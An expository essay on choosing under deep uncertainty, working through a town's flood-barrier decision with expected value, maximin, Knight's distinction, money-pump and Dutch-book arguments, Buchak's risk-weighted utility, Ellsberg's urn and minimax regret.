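# Expected value, fear and rational choice when outcomes cannot be known

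## Risk, deep uncertainty and two ways of deciding

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what will follow from their choices. Much of the field deals with bets, investments and insurance, where the chooser can consult a long record of similar cases. Choosing is harder when no such record exists or informed people read it differently, and someone must choose before anybody can learn how the choice will turn out. A coastal town deciding this year whether to build a flood barrier is in roughly that position. The storm that would justify the expense may arrive in ten years or not within the barrier's lifetime, and the town cannot wait for it because the barrier takes years to build. Governments face similar choices over pandemics and climate change, and now over advanced artificial intelligence, whose dangers experts dispute and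 nobody can fully test in advance.

The town can choose in two ways. It can weigh every outcome by its probability and take the option with the best weighted total. Or it can guard against the outcome it fears most, accepting that in most futures it will have paid for protection it did not need. People have long disagreed about which of these a rational agent should do. This disagreement rests on another, about whether fear makes people choose better or worse.

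### The town's choice

Suppose the town's engineers consider three possible futures: no storm surge (a surge is sea water that a storm pushes ashore), a moderate surge and an extreme one. A full barrier costs 60 million and prevents all damage in every case. A partial defence costs 20 million but allows 10 million of damage in a moderate surge and 90 million in an extreme one. With no defence, the town spends nothing but suffers 100 million of damage in a moderate surge and 200 million in an extreme one. Suppose the council accepts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three futures.

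| Net result in millions | No surge (0.7) | Moderate surge (0.2) | Extreme surge (0.1) | Expected value | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full barrier | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Partial defence | −20 | −30 | −110 | −31 | −110 |
| No defence | 0 | −100 | −200 | −40 | −200 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

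- Full barrier: 0.7 × (−60) + 0.2 × (−60) + 0.1 × (−60) = −60
- Partial defence: 0.7 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−110) = −14 − 6 − 11 = −31
- No defence: 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−200) = 0 − 20 − 20 = −40

The partial defence has the best expected value, at −31 million. That is roughly what such towns would lose on average if a great many of them made the same choice at the same odds, though no possible future costs this town exactly 31 million.

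Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −60, −110 and −200, so under maximin the council would choose the full barrier. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the choice would be the same even if the chance of an extreme surge were one in a million. Under the council's own probabilities, choosing the barrier for its better worst case costs 29 million in expected value.

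*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes the orthodox theory, in which a rational agent has a probability for each future and a utility for each consequence, and maximises expected utility. The calculation is the same as for expected money, but outcomes are measured by how much they matter to the agent. A council that would go bankrupt after losing 110 million may give that loss far more weight than its monetary value. If it weighted the loss as heavily as one of 400 million and kept the partial defence's other figures unchanged, the partial defence and the full barrier would have the same expected utility. An agent can therefore give a disaster much more weight and still maximise expected utility. Maximin goes further because it ignores probabilities altogether.

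The council's answer also holds if the odds are quite far off. If the probability of a moderate surge stays at 20 per cent and only that of an extreme surge changes, the partial defence has the best expected value from just under 2 per cent up to about 42 per cent. Below that range it is better to build nothing, and above it the full barrier is best.

### Where the probabilities come from

The example took the council's three probabilities as given. The American economist Frank Knight thought that the source of such numbers made a great difference, and in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) he sorted them into three kinds. *A priori* probabilities follow from the structure of a situation, as with a fair die. Statistical probabilities come from counting, as when an insurer tallies fires among many similar houses. Estimates are judgements about a case so unusual that nobody can assemble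 a class of similar ones to count. Knight's example was a manufacturer who is considering enlarging his works. He calculates as well as he can, but he has no set of sufficiently similar expansions from which to work out how likely he is to be wrong.

Knight used "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the rest, for an economic reason. A firm that knows the odds can pool many ventures and turn its losses into a fixed cost, like rent. Nobody can pool a hazard that is unlike any other, and Knight traced business profit to hazards of this kind. He thought cases ranged continuously from the insurer's nearly uniform group to the wholly unique judgement, and he doubted that either extreme ever occurs in practice. The town falls somewhere in between, because it may have decades of tide records but perhaps no extreme surge in them.

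Knight argued that when only a single case is at issue, the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because a person turns an opinion into a rough ratio of successes to trials and then feels toward it as toward any other probability. Readers often take him to have shown the opposite, that uncertainty calls for a different rule of choice. He did add that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a choice as isolated, since gains and losses tend to even out over a life, except when a decision puts one's whole fortune or one's life at stake. He also held that one's attitude should depend on the size of the stakes and how often stakes of that size are likely to recur, as well as on the odds. Much of the later argument between expected value and caution is about how widely to apply his exception for decisions that put everything at stake.

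### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts now work with a broader notion than Knight's. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, wrote of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces at work affect one another;
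- the probabilities to attach to the key variables in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses nearly the same definition, according to Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*. They point out that climate scientists can project average global temperature far more accurately than the heaviest rainfall in one river basin, but a flood planner needs the rainfall projection.

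For the town, deep uncertainty would affect much more than the probabilities. Hydrologists might disagree about whether warmer seas will bring stronger storms, and therefore about which model to use. Residents might disagree about whether a barrier that ruins the fishing harbour really costs only 60 million. The table might also be missing columns. Helgeson notes that a table of this kind presupposes a decision maker who has already identified every contingency that matters, but the town's table has no column for a river flood that arrives from behind the barrier.

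The definition combines two conditions that can occur separately, not knowing and not agreeing. If one councillor's credence in an extreme surge (her degree of confidence, between 0 and 1) is 0.05 and another's is 0.5, each has a definite probability to use, but the council has no agreed one to put into the expected value calculation. The disagreement affects the decision, because the calculation favours the partial defence at 0.05 and the full barrier at 0.5. With credences of 0.05 and 0.3, the councillors would still disagree about the probability of a surge, but both would favour the partial defence. A theory of what one rational person should do with her own doubts may therefore not settle what a divided group should do.

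### Randomness, ignorance and the deadline

Writers on risk also distinguish randomness from ignorance, usually calling them aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces randomness. Even if she knows the odds exactly, she cannot predict where the ball will stop. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds a player who must choose among several wheels without knowing how any of them works. That player also faces ignorance, which she could reduce by watching the wheels.

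Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) write in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact in engineering. Wind on a building is one example. The gusts are random, but engineers estimate their long-run pattern from limited records, so "we are looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality," as the paper puts it. More decades of tide records would likewise make the town's estimate of 0.1 more precise, but the council still would not know whether the surge will come.

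The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, made the distinction between ignorance and randomness depend on the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic (ignorance) if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (randomness) if not. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise observes that a richer model may explain what another model treats as irreducible noise.

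*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) illustrates this with a small example from machine learning, in which the available data have no bearing on a hidden fact. The measured uncertainty stays at log 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, however much more of the same data one collects. Yet a single observation taken somewhere else removes it. The uncertainty is plain ignorance, and whether anyone can reduce it depends on which observations they can make. The town may have the same trouble. A century of readings from ordinary winters is little guide to how the sea wall will behave in an extreme surge. Observing an extreme surge would settle the question, but the town wants to be ready before one comes.

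For a decision, then, the useful distinction is between what the chooser could find out before the deadline and what she could not. The example lets us estimate the value of finding out more. If the council could learn in advance which future was coming, it would build nothing in the first, the partial defence in the second and the full barrier in the third, for an expected result of 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−60) = −12. Its best choice without that knowledge is worth −31. Perfect foresight would thus be worth 19 million. No study or delay can be worth more than that, and most are worth much less. A study that moved the probability of an extreme surge from 0.10 to 0.13 would not change the council's choice, and if the council waits, the storm may come before anything is built.

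People also misjudge how much waiting will reveal. According to Lempert and colleagues, the IPCC's 1990 report expressed confidence that uncertainties in climate forecasts would shrink, while its 1995 report acknowledged that surprises in the climate system might make some predictions inherently unreliable. *Managing deep uncertainty*, by the policy analyst Kwakkel, seems to go too far in using "irreducible" and "deep" as synonyms, because a deep disagreement between two hydrologists today may be over in five years. If the town can safely wait that long, it should consider doing so. Deep uncertainty becomes a problem for the theory of choice when the decision must be made before the disagreement is resolved.

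### Good decisions and bad outcomes

Suppose the council builds the partial defence and an extreme surge arrives in the third year. The town loses 110 million, when a barrier would have limited the loss to 60 million. The council took the option with the best expected value on the figures it had, and knew there was a one in ten chance of this outcome, but residents say it chose badly. A neighbouring town that faced the same odds and built nothing has spent nothing and looks shrewd, because it saw no surge, which had a seven in ten chance. Each of the three options gives the best result in exactly one future, so anyone who judges by results alone will approve whichever option suited the weather that came. Likewise, if a barrier never meets a surge, that does not show that building it was a waste.

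It is fairer to judge the council on what it could have known at the time, whether it considered the sensible options and sought the available evidence, and whether it weighed that evidence defensibly. Outcomes across many decisions still provide some evidence about a person's judgement. Knight observed that we can form an opinion of someone's judgement by grouping together the decisions they have made in all sorts of situations, and he thought that businesses choose their managers largely on this basis. But a town that makes one such decision in a century hardly provides enough cases for this method, and where a bad outcome would destroy the chooser, the survivors' record contains only successes.

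### Why emotion belongs to the subject

The example has so far given the councillors' probabilities but left out their feelings. A councillor who saw the harbour flood as a child may think of little but the extreme surge, whether its probability is 0.1 or 0.001, because she pictures the same flooded streets in both cases. Similarly, Knight wrote that people commonly refuse a small chance of a large loss even when the odds are in their favour, and he counted this among the departures from sound logic. Defenders of caution would dispute that judgement, at least when nobody could recover from the loss.

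Fear of this sort can lead to the same choice as maximin, but a calm council might also adopt maximin because it distrusts every available probability, while a frightened one might rush into a visible measure, such as sandbags on the promenade, that does nothing for the worst case. Fear may also help, by making someone ask about the river behind the barrier. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how fear changes choices and what happens when people try to manage it. Any deliberate or habitual attempt to change which emotions one has, or how strongly one has them, is called emotion regulation. A councillor who reminds herself that the flood she remembers came before the town had storm warnings is using a form of it called reappraisal, which here means thinking differently about the cause of her fear. Her fear may subside even though every number in the table stays the same. She may then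 choose better if fear was making her overrate the danger, or worse if fear was the only thing making her look at it.

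## Arguments for maximising expected value

To judge whether fear makes the council choose better or worse, we need a standard of good choice, and most decision theorists use expected utility. The most familiar argument for maximising it is that doing so gives better results in the long run. But the town will choose only once, so defenders have also looked for arguments that do not depend on repetition.

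### The long run

The long-run argument starts from the law of large numbers. If someone repeats a gamble many times and the results are independent, her average result will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected value. Over many rounds, someone who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value will therefore almost certainly end up ahead of someone who always takes the one with the lower.

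If a hundred towns, each with the council's probabilities and its own independent weather, all built the partial defence and shared the costs equally, each would pay between 26 and 36 million about 95 per cent of the time, close to the expected 31 million. A town on its own could have to pay 110 million, and the lower average would not reduce its bill.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same objection about careers and marriages, which people choose a few times at most. It adds that the trials must be independent, and often they aren't. If the hundred towns lie along one coast, a single storm may hit them all, and sharing the costs then hardly helps. A defender can answer that a person makes thousands of different choices in a lifetime, and that some versions of the law of large numbers cover a series of different gambles. But those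 versions require that no single gamble be large enough to dominate the total, which excludes much the same cases as Knight's exception for decisions that stake everything.

Even a real series of bets may not give the comfort people expect from it. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Samuelson recalls offering his lunch companions a coin bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. Samuelson proved that if the colleague maximised expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, he had to refuse the hundred as well. He would refuse the last bet whatever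 the first 99 had brought him, which would make the 99th bet the last, so he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. In *Adding Risks* (1999), Ross points out that the law of large numbers applies to the average result per bet, but the colleague would receive the total, and the range of possible totals widens with each bet.

Samuelson's condition is strong. He conceded that someone who would take the single bet if they were richer might reasonably accept a long series, and Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, credits Ross and others with examples. Samuelson also thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, because a hundred full-sized bets multiply the risk instead of dividing it. Pooling helps the hundred towns in the same way, since each bears only a hundredth of every loss. The long-run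 argument therefore applies much better to a national government that insures many coasts than to a town that pays for its own.

Repeating a gamble can do harm when each result multiplies the wealth left by the last. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) describes a fair coin that adds 50 per cent to a gambler's wealth on heads and takes away 40 per cent on tails. Her expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run she loses about 5 per cent a round. If she starts with $1,000, her expected wealth after a hundred rounds is about $131,500. With fifty heads and fifty tails, though, she has about $5 left, and her chance of finishing ahead is only about 14 per cent. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that a few enormous winners account for almost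 all of the average.

The problem is worse still if a loss can end the series. Suppose a gambler stakes all her wealth on a bet that triples it with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves her with nothing. The bet's expected value is 2.7 times her stake. But if she keeps staking everything she has, her chance of having anything left after twenty bets is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of cases, she goes broke and can't keep betting long enough for her luck to even out.

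Both games are a problem for maximising expected money, but not for maximising expected utility. A gambler whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would refuse the coin game, because 0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.6 is about −0.05. Some economists propose that everyone should maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth. Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, objected that a strategy that is almost certain to win in the end can still have lower expected utility than another. For instance, a charity that valued every extra dollar equally would accept the coin game for the rare huge winnings.

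### Representation theorems

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published an argument that applies even to a single choice. They considered preferences between gambles with known probabilities, and they laid down conditions, or axioms, that such preferences should meet. In words, the main ones are:

- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two gambles, and her preferences are transitive: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
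- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to one that gives B with the same probability, and otherwise C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, provided that its chance of A is high enough, and another is worse than B because its chance of A is too low.

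They proved that if someone's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The town example shows roughly how the proof works. We assign a utility of 1 to the town's best outcome, spending and losing nothing, and 0 to its worst, losing 200 million. We then ask the council what chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst would be exactly as good as losing 110 million for certain. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. Suppose the council says 0.3, and gives 0.95 for a loss of 20 million, 0.9 for 30 million and 0.75 for 60 million. By independence, we can replace each outcome of the partial defence with the gamble the council considers equally good. The partial defence is then equivalent to a chance of the best outcome of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.875, which is its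 expected utility. The full barrier has an expected utility of 0.75, so the council should prefer the partial defence.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched in 1926 how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He used bets on a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake and believes to degree one half to compare the gaps in value between outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage later gave a full theory for choices between acts whose results depend on the state of the world. If the council would rather have a prize depend on a moderate surge than on an extreme one, then on Savage's definition it considers the moderate surge more likely. Savage used the sure-thing principle in place of independence. If two plans have the same result whenever no surge comes, the council should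 choose between them only by what happens in a surge, whatever that shared result is.

These theorems show that an agent who obeys the axioms chooses *as if* she were maximising expected utility. She need not calculate anything. Nor does she prefer an option because its expected utility is high, since the theorist chooses the utilities to fit her preferences. Concluding that rational people maximise expected utility takes two further steps, both of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls controversial. The first is that the axioms are requirements of rationality. The second is that someone we can describe in this way really has those probabilities and utilities. We could also describe the same preferences using degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and a rule other than expected utility.

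Savage's axioms also require the agent to compare acts that nobody could perform, because he assumed that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in every state of the world. The encyclopedia gives a doubtful case, an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor wipes out the human race. This problem is minor when choosing a sea wall, but it matters more for decisions about human extinction, where the state of the world may largely determine which outcomes are possible.

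### Money pumps and Dutch books

One way to support the axioms themselves is to show that people who break them can end up paying for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. He holds the contract for the full professorship. The dean offers him the assistant post for $20, then the associate post for another $20, and then the full professorship for $20 more. He prefers each offer to the contract he holds, so he accepts all three and ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

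If the professor knew what was coming, he could stop after the first trade, but a better-designed series of offers gets money out of him even when he knows all of them in advance. The dean first offers to let him keep the full professorship for a small fee, with no further offers. If he declines, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he declines that, the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would swap the full post for the assistant one. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate post. So his first choice is between paying to keep the full professorship and ending up with the associate post, and he pays. Yet he could have kept the full professorship for nothing by declining all three offers.

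Dutch-book arguments use the same strategy to defend the laws of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial. She is therefore willing to pay 51 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $1.02 and gets back $1, so she loses 2 cents whatever happens. If her credences obeyed the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices could guarantee her a loss.

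The sure loss is better understood as a sign of inconsistency, as Ramsey thought. She has put a price of $1.02 on something that she can see is worth $1. That is a fault in her valuations even if she refuses to bet, never meets anyone who wants to exploit her, or makes a certain gain because someone buys both bets from her at those prices. The argument still assumes that her credences fix the prices she should accept.

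*Money-Pump Arguments* is less successful in defending continuity. Someone may prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse any risk of death for the second bar. An exploiter could in principle charge her a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk, but she would get a lower risk of death in return. Anyone who gives one outcome absolute priority over everything else violates continuity. Hardly anyone lives that way, since people risk death crossing roads to buy candy, but it is less obvious that living that way would be irrational.

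### What the axioms leave open

An agent can obey all the axioms and still be very cautious. Suppose the town has reserves of 120 million and cannot borrow, so it cannot risk doing nothing, which could cost 200 million. The full barrier would leave it with 60 million for certain, while the partial defence would leave it with 100, 90 or 10 million. If halving its remaining money always hurts the town equally (a logarithmic utility function), the partial defence is as good as having 78 million left for certain, so the council should choose it. If, with the same probabilities and amounts, each further halving hurts twice as much as the one before (a utility of −1 divided by the money left), the partial defence is only as good as 52 million for certain, and the council should build the full barrier. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar point in 1738 with a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000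 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it may be reasonable for a rich man but not for a pauper. If utility has no limit, even a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else.

The axioms also say almost nothing about which probabilities to hold. Suppose a second group of engineers reads the tide records differently and gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for no surge, a moderate surge and an extreme one. With outcomes measured in money again, the expected values become:

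- Full barrier: −60
- Partial defence: 0.8 × (−20) + 0.15 × (−30) + 0.05 × (−110) = −16 − 4.5 − 5.5 = −26
- No defence: 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.05 × (−200) = −15 − 10 = −25

Building nothing is now the best option, though only by 1 million. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and no bookmaker could make a certain profit from either. Other theorists would let the council use more than one probability for each outcome. Many people would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones, as in Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments, and this preference violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

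The principle of indifference, an old way of choosing probabilities, gives possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to consider one more likely than another. With a third each for the town's three futures, the partial defence has an expected value of about −53, against −60 for the full barrier and −100 for no defence. But an engineer might point out that an extreme surge can come with a west wind or a north wind, which makes four possibilities. At a quarter each, the two kinds of extreme surge have a combined probability of one half. The expected value of the partial defence then falls to −67.5, and the full barrier becomes the best option even though nobody has learned anything new about the sea.

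John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name in 1921, tried to restrict it to possibilities that nobody can split into further possibilities of the same kind. That works for the six faces of a die, but not for a quantity that varies continuously. Suppose the council knows only that the highest wave will be between 0 and 4 metres, and that the existing sea wall can withstand waves of up to 2 metres. If it considers all heights equally likely, the wall has a one in two chance of holding. But the energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its height, so if the council considers all energies equally likely, the chance is only one in four. Someone with evidence about waves could say which assumption is more sensible, but the principle would then add little to the evidence.

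### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Under expected utility theory, an agent who dislikes risk has to express that through the utilities of the outcomes. The philosopher Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises her case that this leaves something out. Two people may value every outcome equally and agree on every probability, yet one may care more about how things go in the worse cases. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), adds a risk function, r, to the utilities and probabilities. To use it, list an option's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Then

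REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as the second outcome on the list, P₃ the probability of doing at least as well as the third, and so on. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives an improvement that has a probability of 0.8 a weight of only 0.64.

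Apply this to the town with the second engineers' probabilities, and let utility equal money. Under the partial defence, the worst result is −110. The council has a 0.95 chance of doing at least 80 million better than that, and a 0.8 chance of doing a further 10 million better. With r(p) = p²:

- Partial defence: −110 + 0.95² × 80 + 0.8² × 10 = −110 + 72.2 + 6.4 = −31.4
- No defence: −200 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.8² × 100 = −200 + 90.25 + 64 = −45.75

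The full barrier stays at −60 because its result is certain. With the same probabilities and utilities, a council that maximises expected value would build nothing, but this one would build the partial defence. Quiggin (2002) observes in *Expected utility* that maximin is the limit of this approach. If r is zero for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts.

Buchak's main example is a pair of choices from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Someone maximising expected utility cannot have both preferences, whatever utilities they assign. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies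 that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse. Buchak's theory allows both preferences if, for example, $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 2 and the risk function is r(p) = p². The sure million is then worth 1 and the first gamble 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second choice, the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121. The extra 1 per cent matters more when it makes a good result certain than when it only raises a small chance.

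Defenders of expected utility sometimes reply that the theory can fit these choices too if we describe the outcomes fully. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may well be worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. If the regret is real, it belongs in the utilities. But *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that if we may redescribe outcomes however we like, any series of choices will satisfy the axioms. Buchak rejects the reply as a general account of her theory. A council may dislike the spread of its possible losses without expecting anyone to feel regret.

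Another reply is that risk-weighting leads to avoidable losses. Suppose the person with Allais's preferences has $1 million for certain, and there is an 11 per cent chance that someone will offer to swap it for a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. If the offer came, she would accept, because the gamble would be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her. But before she knows whether it will come, her prospects are the same as in the gamble she rejected in Allais's first choice, worth 0.9901, so she would pay a small fee to prevent the offer. She could keep the million without paying the fee if she planned to refuse the offer and stuck to the plan.

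She can answer that she would do exactly that. But she would then be turning down a gamble she now prefers because of a plan she made earlier, so she must give up the assumption that each choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends that assumption and finds this reply unsatisfactory, while Buchak maintains that none of the arguments shows that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Stefánsson makes a similar point using Samuelson's bets. He argues that the strongest case against the colleague depends on a principle that someone who thinks risk aversion can be rational has good reason to reject. The principle is that if the colleague would rather not add another bet however the earlier ones turn out, he should prefer the smaller package. But someone who cares about the overall spread of results will judge a bet by how it changes the whole package.

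Buchak's theory can account for the colleague's choices. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the single bet is worth −$100 + 0.5² × $300 = −$25, so he refuses it. The package of a hundred bets is worth about $4,150, or about $41 a bet, not far below the expected $50. Someone who weights risk this way and thinks of small bets as part of a long series will therefore behave much like a maximiser of expected value. The two theories differ most over large, one-off choices like the town's, where the long-run argument is weakest.

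Buchak permits people to weight bad outcomes more heavily but does not require it. As Ahmed notes in his review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she agrees that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preferences and denies only that it is necessary. The council could use r(p) = p, p² or something steeper. With the original probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would still choose the partial defence under p², which gives −40.3 against −60 for the barrier. Under p⁵ the partial defence falls to about −61, so the council would choose the barrier. Councillors who agree on the probabilities and the value of every outcome could therefore still disagree about what to build.

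## Arguments for giving the worst case extra weight

Under Buchak's formula, the council can weight worse outcomes as heavily as it likes, but it still needs a probability for each one. If it doesn't trust any single set of probabilities, it can't apply the formula. Some theorists think the lack of a trusted set of probabilities is itself a reason for caution. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives their classic example.

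### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball, a player chooses between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred A to B and D to C. Suppose that someone with these preferences has a probability for each colour. A pays on red and B pays the same amount on black, so if she prefers A, then

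P(red) > P(black).

If she also prefers D to C, then

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line, so no set of probabilities fits both choices. Different utilities would not explain the choices, because the only outcomes are $100 and nothing. Buchak's risk function would not explain them either, since someone who uses it still prefers the higher of two chances at the same prize.

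The player knows that A wins one time in three and D two times in three. B's chance of winning could be anything from zero to two in three, and C's anything from one in three to certainty. She has chosen the known odds both times, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

These choices might have been careless mistakes, so Ellsberg presented his bets to leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms. Others violated the axioms and stood by their choices even after realizing it. Savage himself was in this group when Ellsberg last tested him.

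Ellsberg concluded that many people act as though the worst case were somewhat more likely than they think it is, without expecting it to happen. In his model, the player has a best estimate of the probabilities and a degree of confidence in it, ρ, between 0 and 1. She values a bet at ρ times its expected utility on the best estimate, plus (1 − ρ) times its lowest expected utility on any estimate she considers reasonable. Suppose her best estimate is thirty balls of each colour and ρ is 0.5. If we measure value by the chance of winning, A is worth 1/3 and B 1/6, while D is worth 2/3 and C 1/2, so she prefers A to B and D to C, as people commonly do. A minority preferred the unknown odds both times, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

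The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against paying extra to avoid unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the player may choose which colour wins. If she tosses a coin to choose the colour, she has exactly an even chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever is in it, so Raiffa saw no reason to pay extra to draw from the known one. One answer is that after the toss she holds a bet on a particular colour at unknown odds, and may wish she could swap it. Whether that matters depends on whether she should judge the plan as a whole or each choice as it comes, a question that also divided Buchak from her critics. Tossing a coin would not protect the town from uncertainty in the same way. If the council tossed one to choose between the full barrier and no defence, an extreme surge would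 still cost it far more on average than a calm century.

### How common ambiguity aversion is

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, tested 501 people with bags of coloured chips. In the version closest to Ellsberg's, participants could draw from a bag with 50 winning chips out of 100, or from a bag with two colours in unknown proportions. They picked their winning colour before they knew what it was for, so they had little reason to suspect that the bag was stacked against them. In other versions, the bag could hold ten colours, which made the chance of drawing the chosen colour about 10 per cent, or participants lost €20 for drawing their colour instead of winning it. Each participant saw only one version.

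The researchers also asked each person what known chance they considered as good as the unknown bag. They called people neutral if they answered roughly 50 per cent with two colours, or 10 per cent with ten.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | Chose the unknown bag (without the neutral participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| Even chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
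| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |

People leaned towards the known odds by more than chance would easily explain only in the first version, and the preference there was weak. The median participant considered the unknown bag as good as a known chance of 48 per cent. Between 63 and 78 per cent of people were neutral, depending on the version. The rest tended to avoid unknown odds for likely gains and unlikely losses, and to seek them for unlikely gains and likely losses. But only 17 to 26 people in each version were not neutral, so the percentages for this group are rough. The town's problem most resembles an unlikely loss. In that version, most participants chose the unknown bag, but most of those with a clear preference avoided it.

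Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) found in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* that a large majority of their subjects were neutral toward ambiguity and few were averse to it. Many others made choices that fitted no consistent attitude.

Ambiguity aversion therefore seems too patchy to count as a general fact about people. Whether it is rational is a separate question, just as we cannot tell whether Allais's choices are sensible from how popular they are. In *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2013) note that many economists consider Ellsberg's pattern a mistake, while some eminent theorists defend it as a sensible response to poor information. They think reasonable people can disagree about this and that policy analysis should give some weight to both views.

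### Four rules for the town

If the council does not use a single set of probabilities, it needs another rule. Under maximin, as we saw, it would build the full barrier. Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, in 1951. The regret of an option in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result available in that future. The council would choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

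| Regret in millions | No surge | Moderate surge | Extreme surge | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full barrier | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Partial defence | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| No defence | 0 | 70 | 140 | 140 |

Under minimax regret, the council would build the partial defence. This rule takes into account the money the town might waste as well as the harm it might suffer, whereas maximin considers only the harm. If the council built a full barrier and no surge ever came, the regret would be 60 million.

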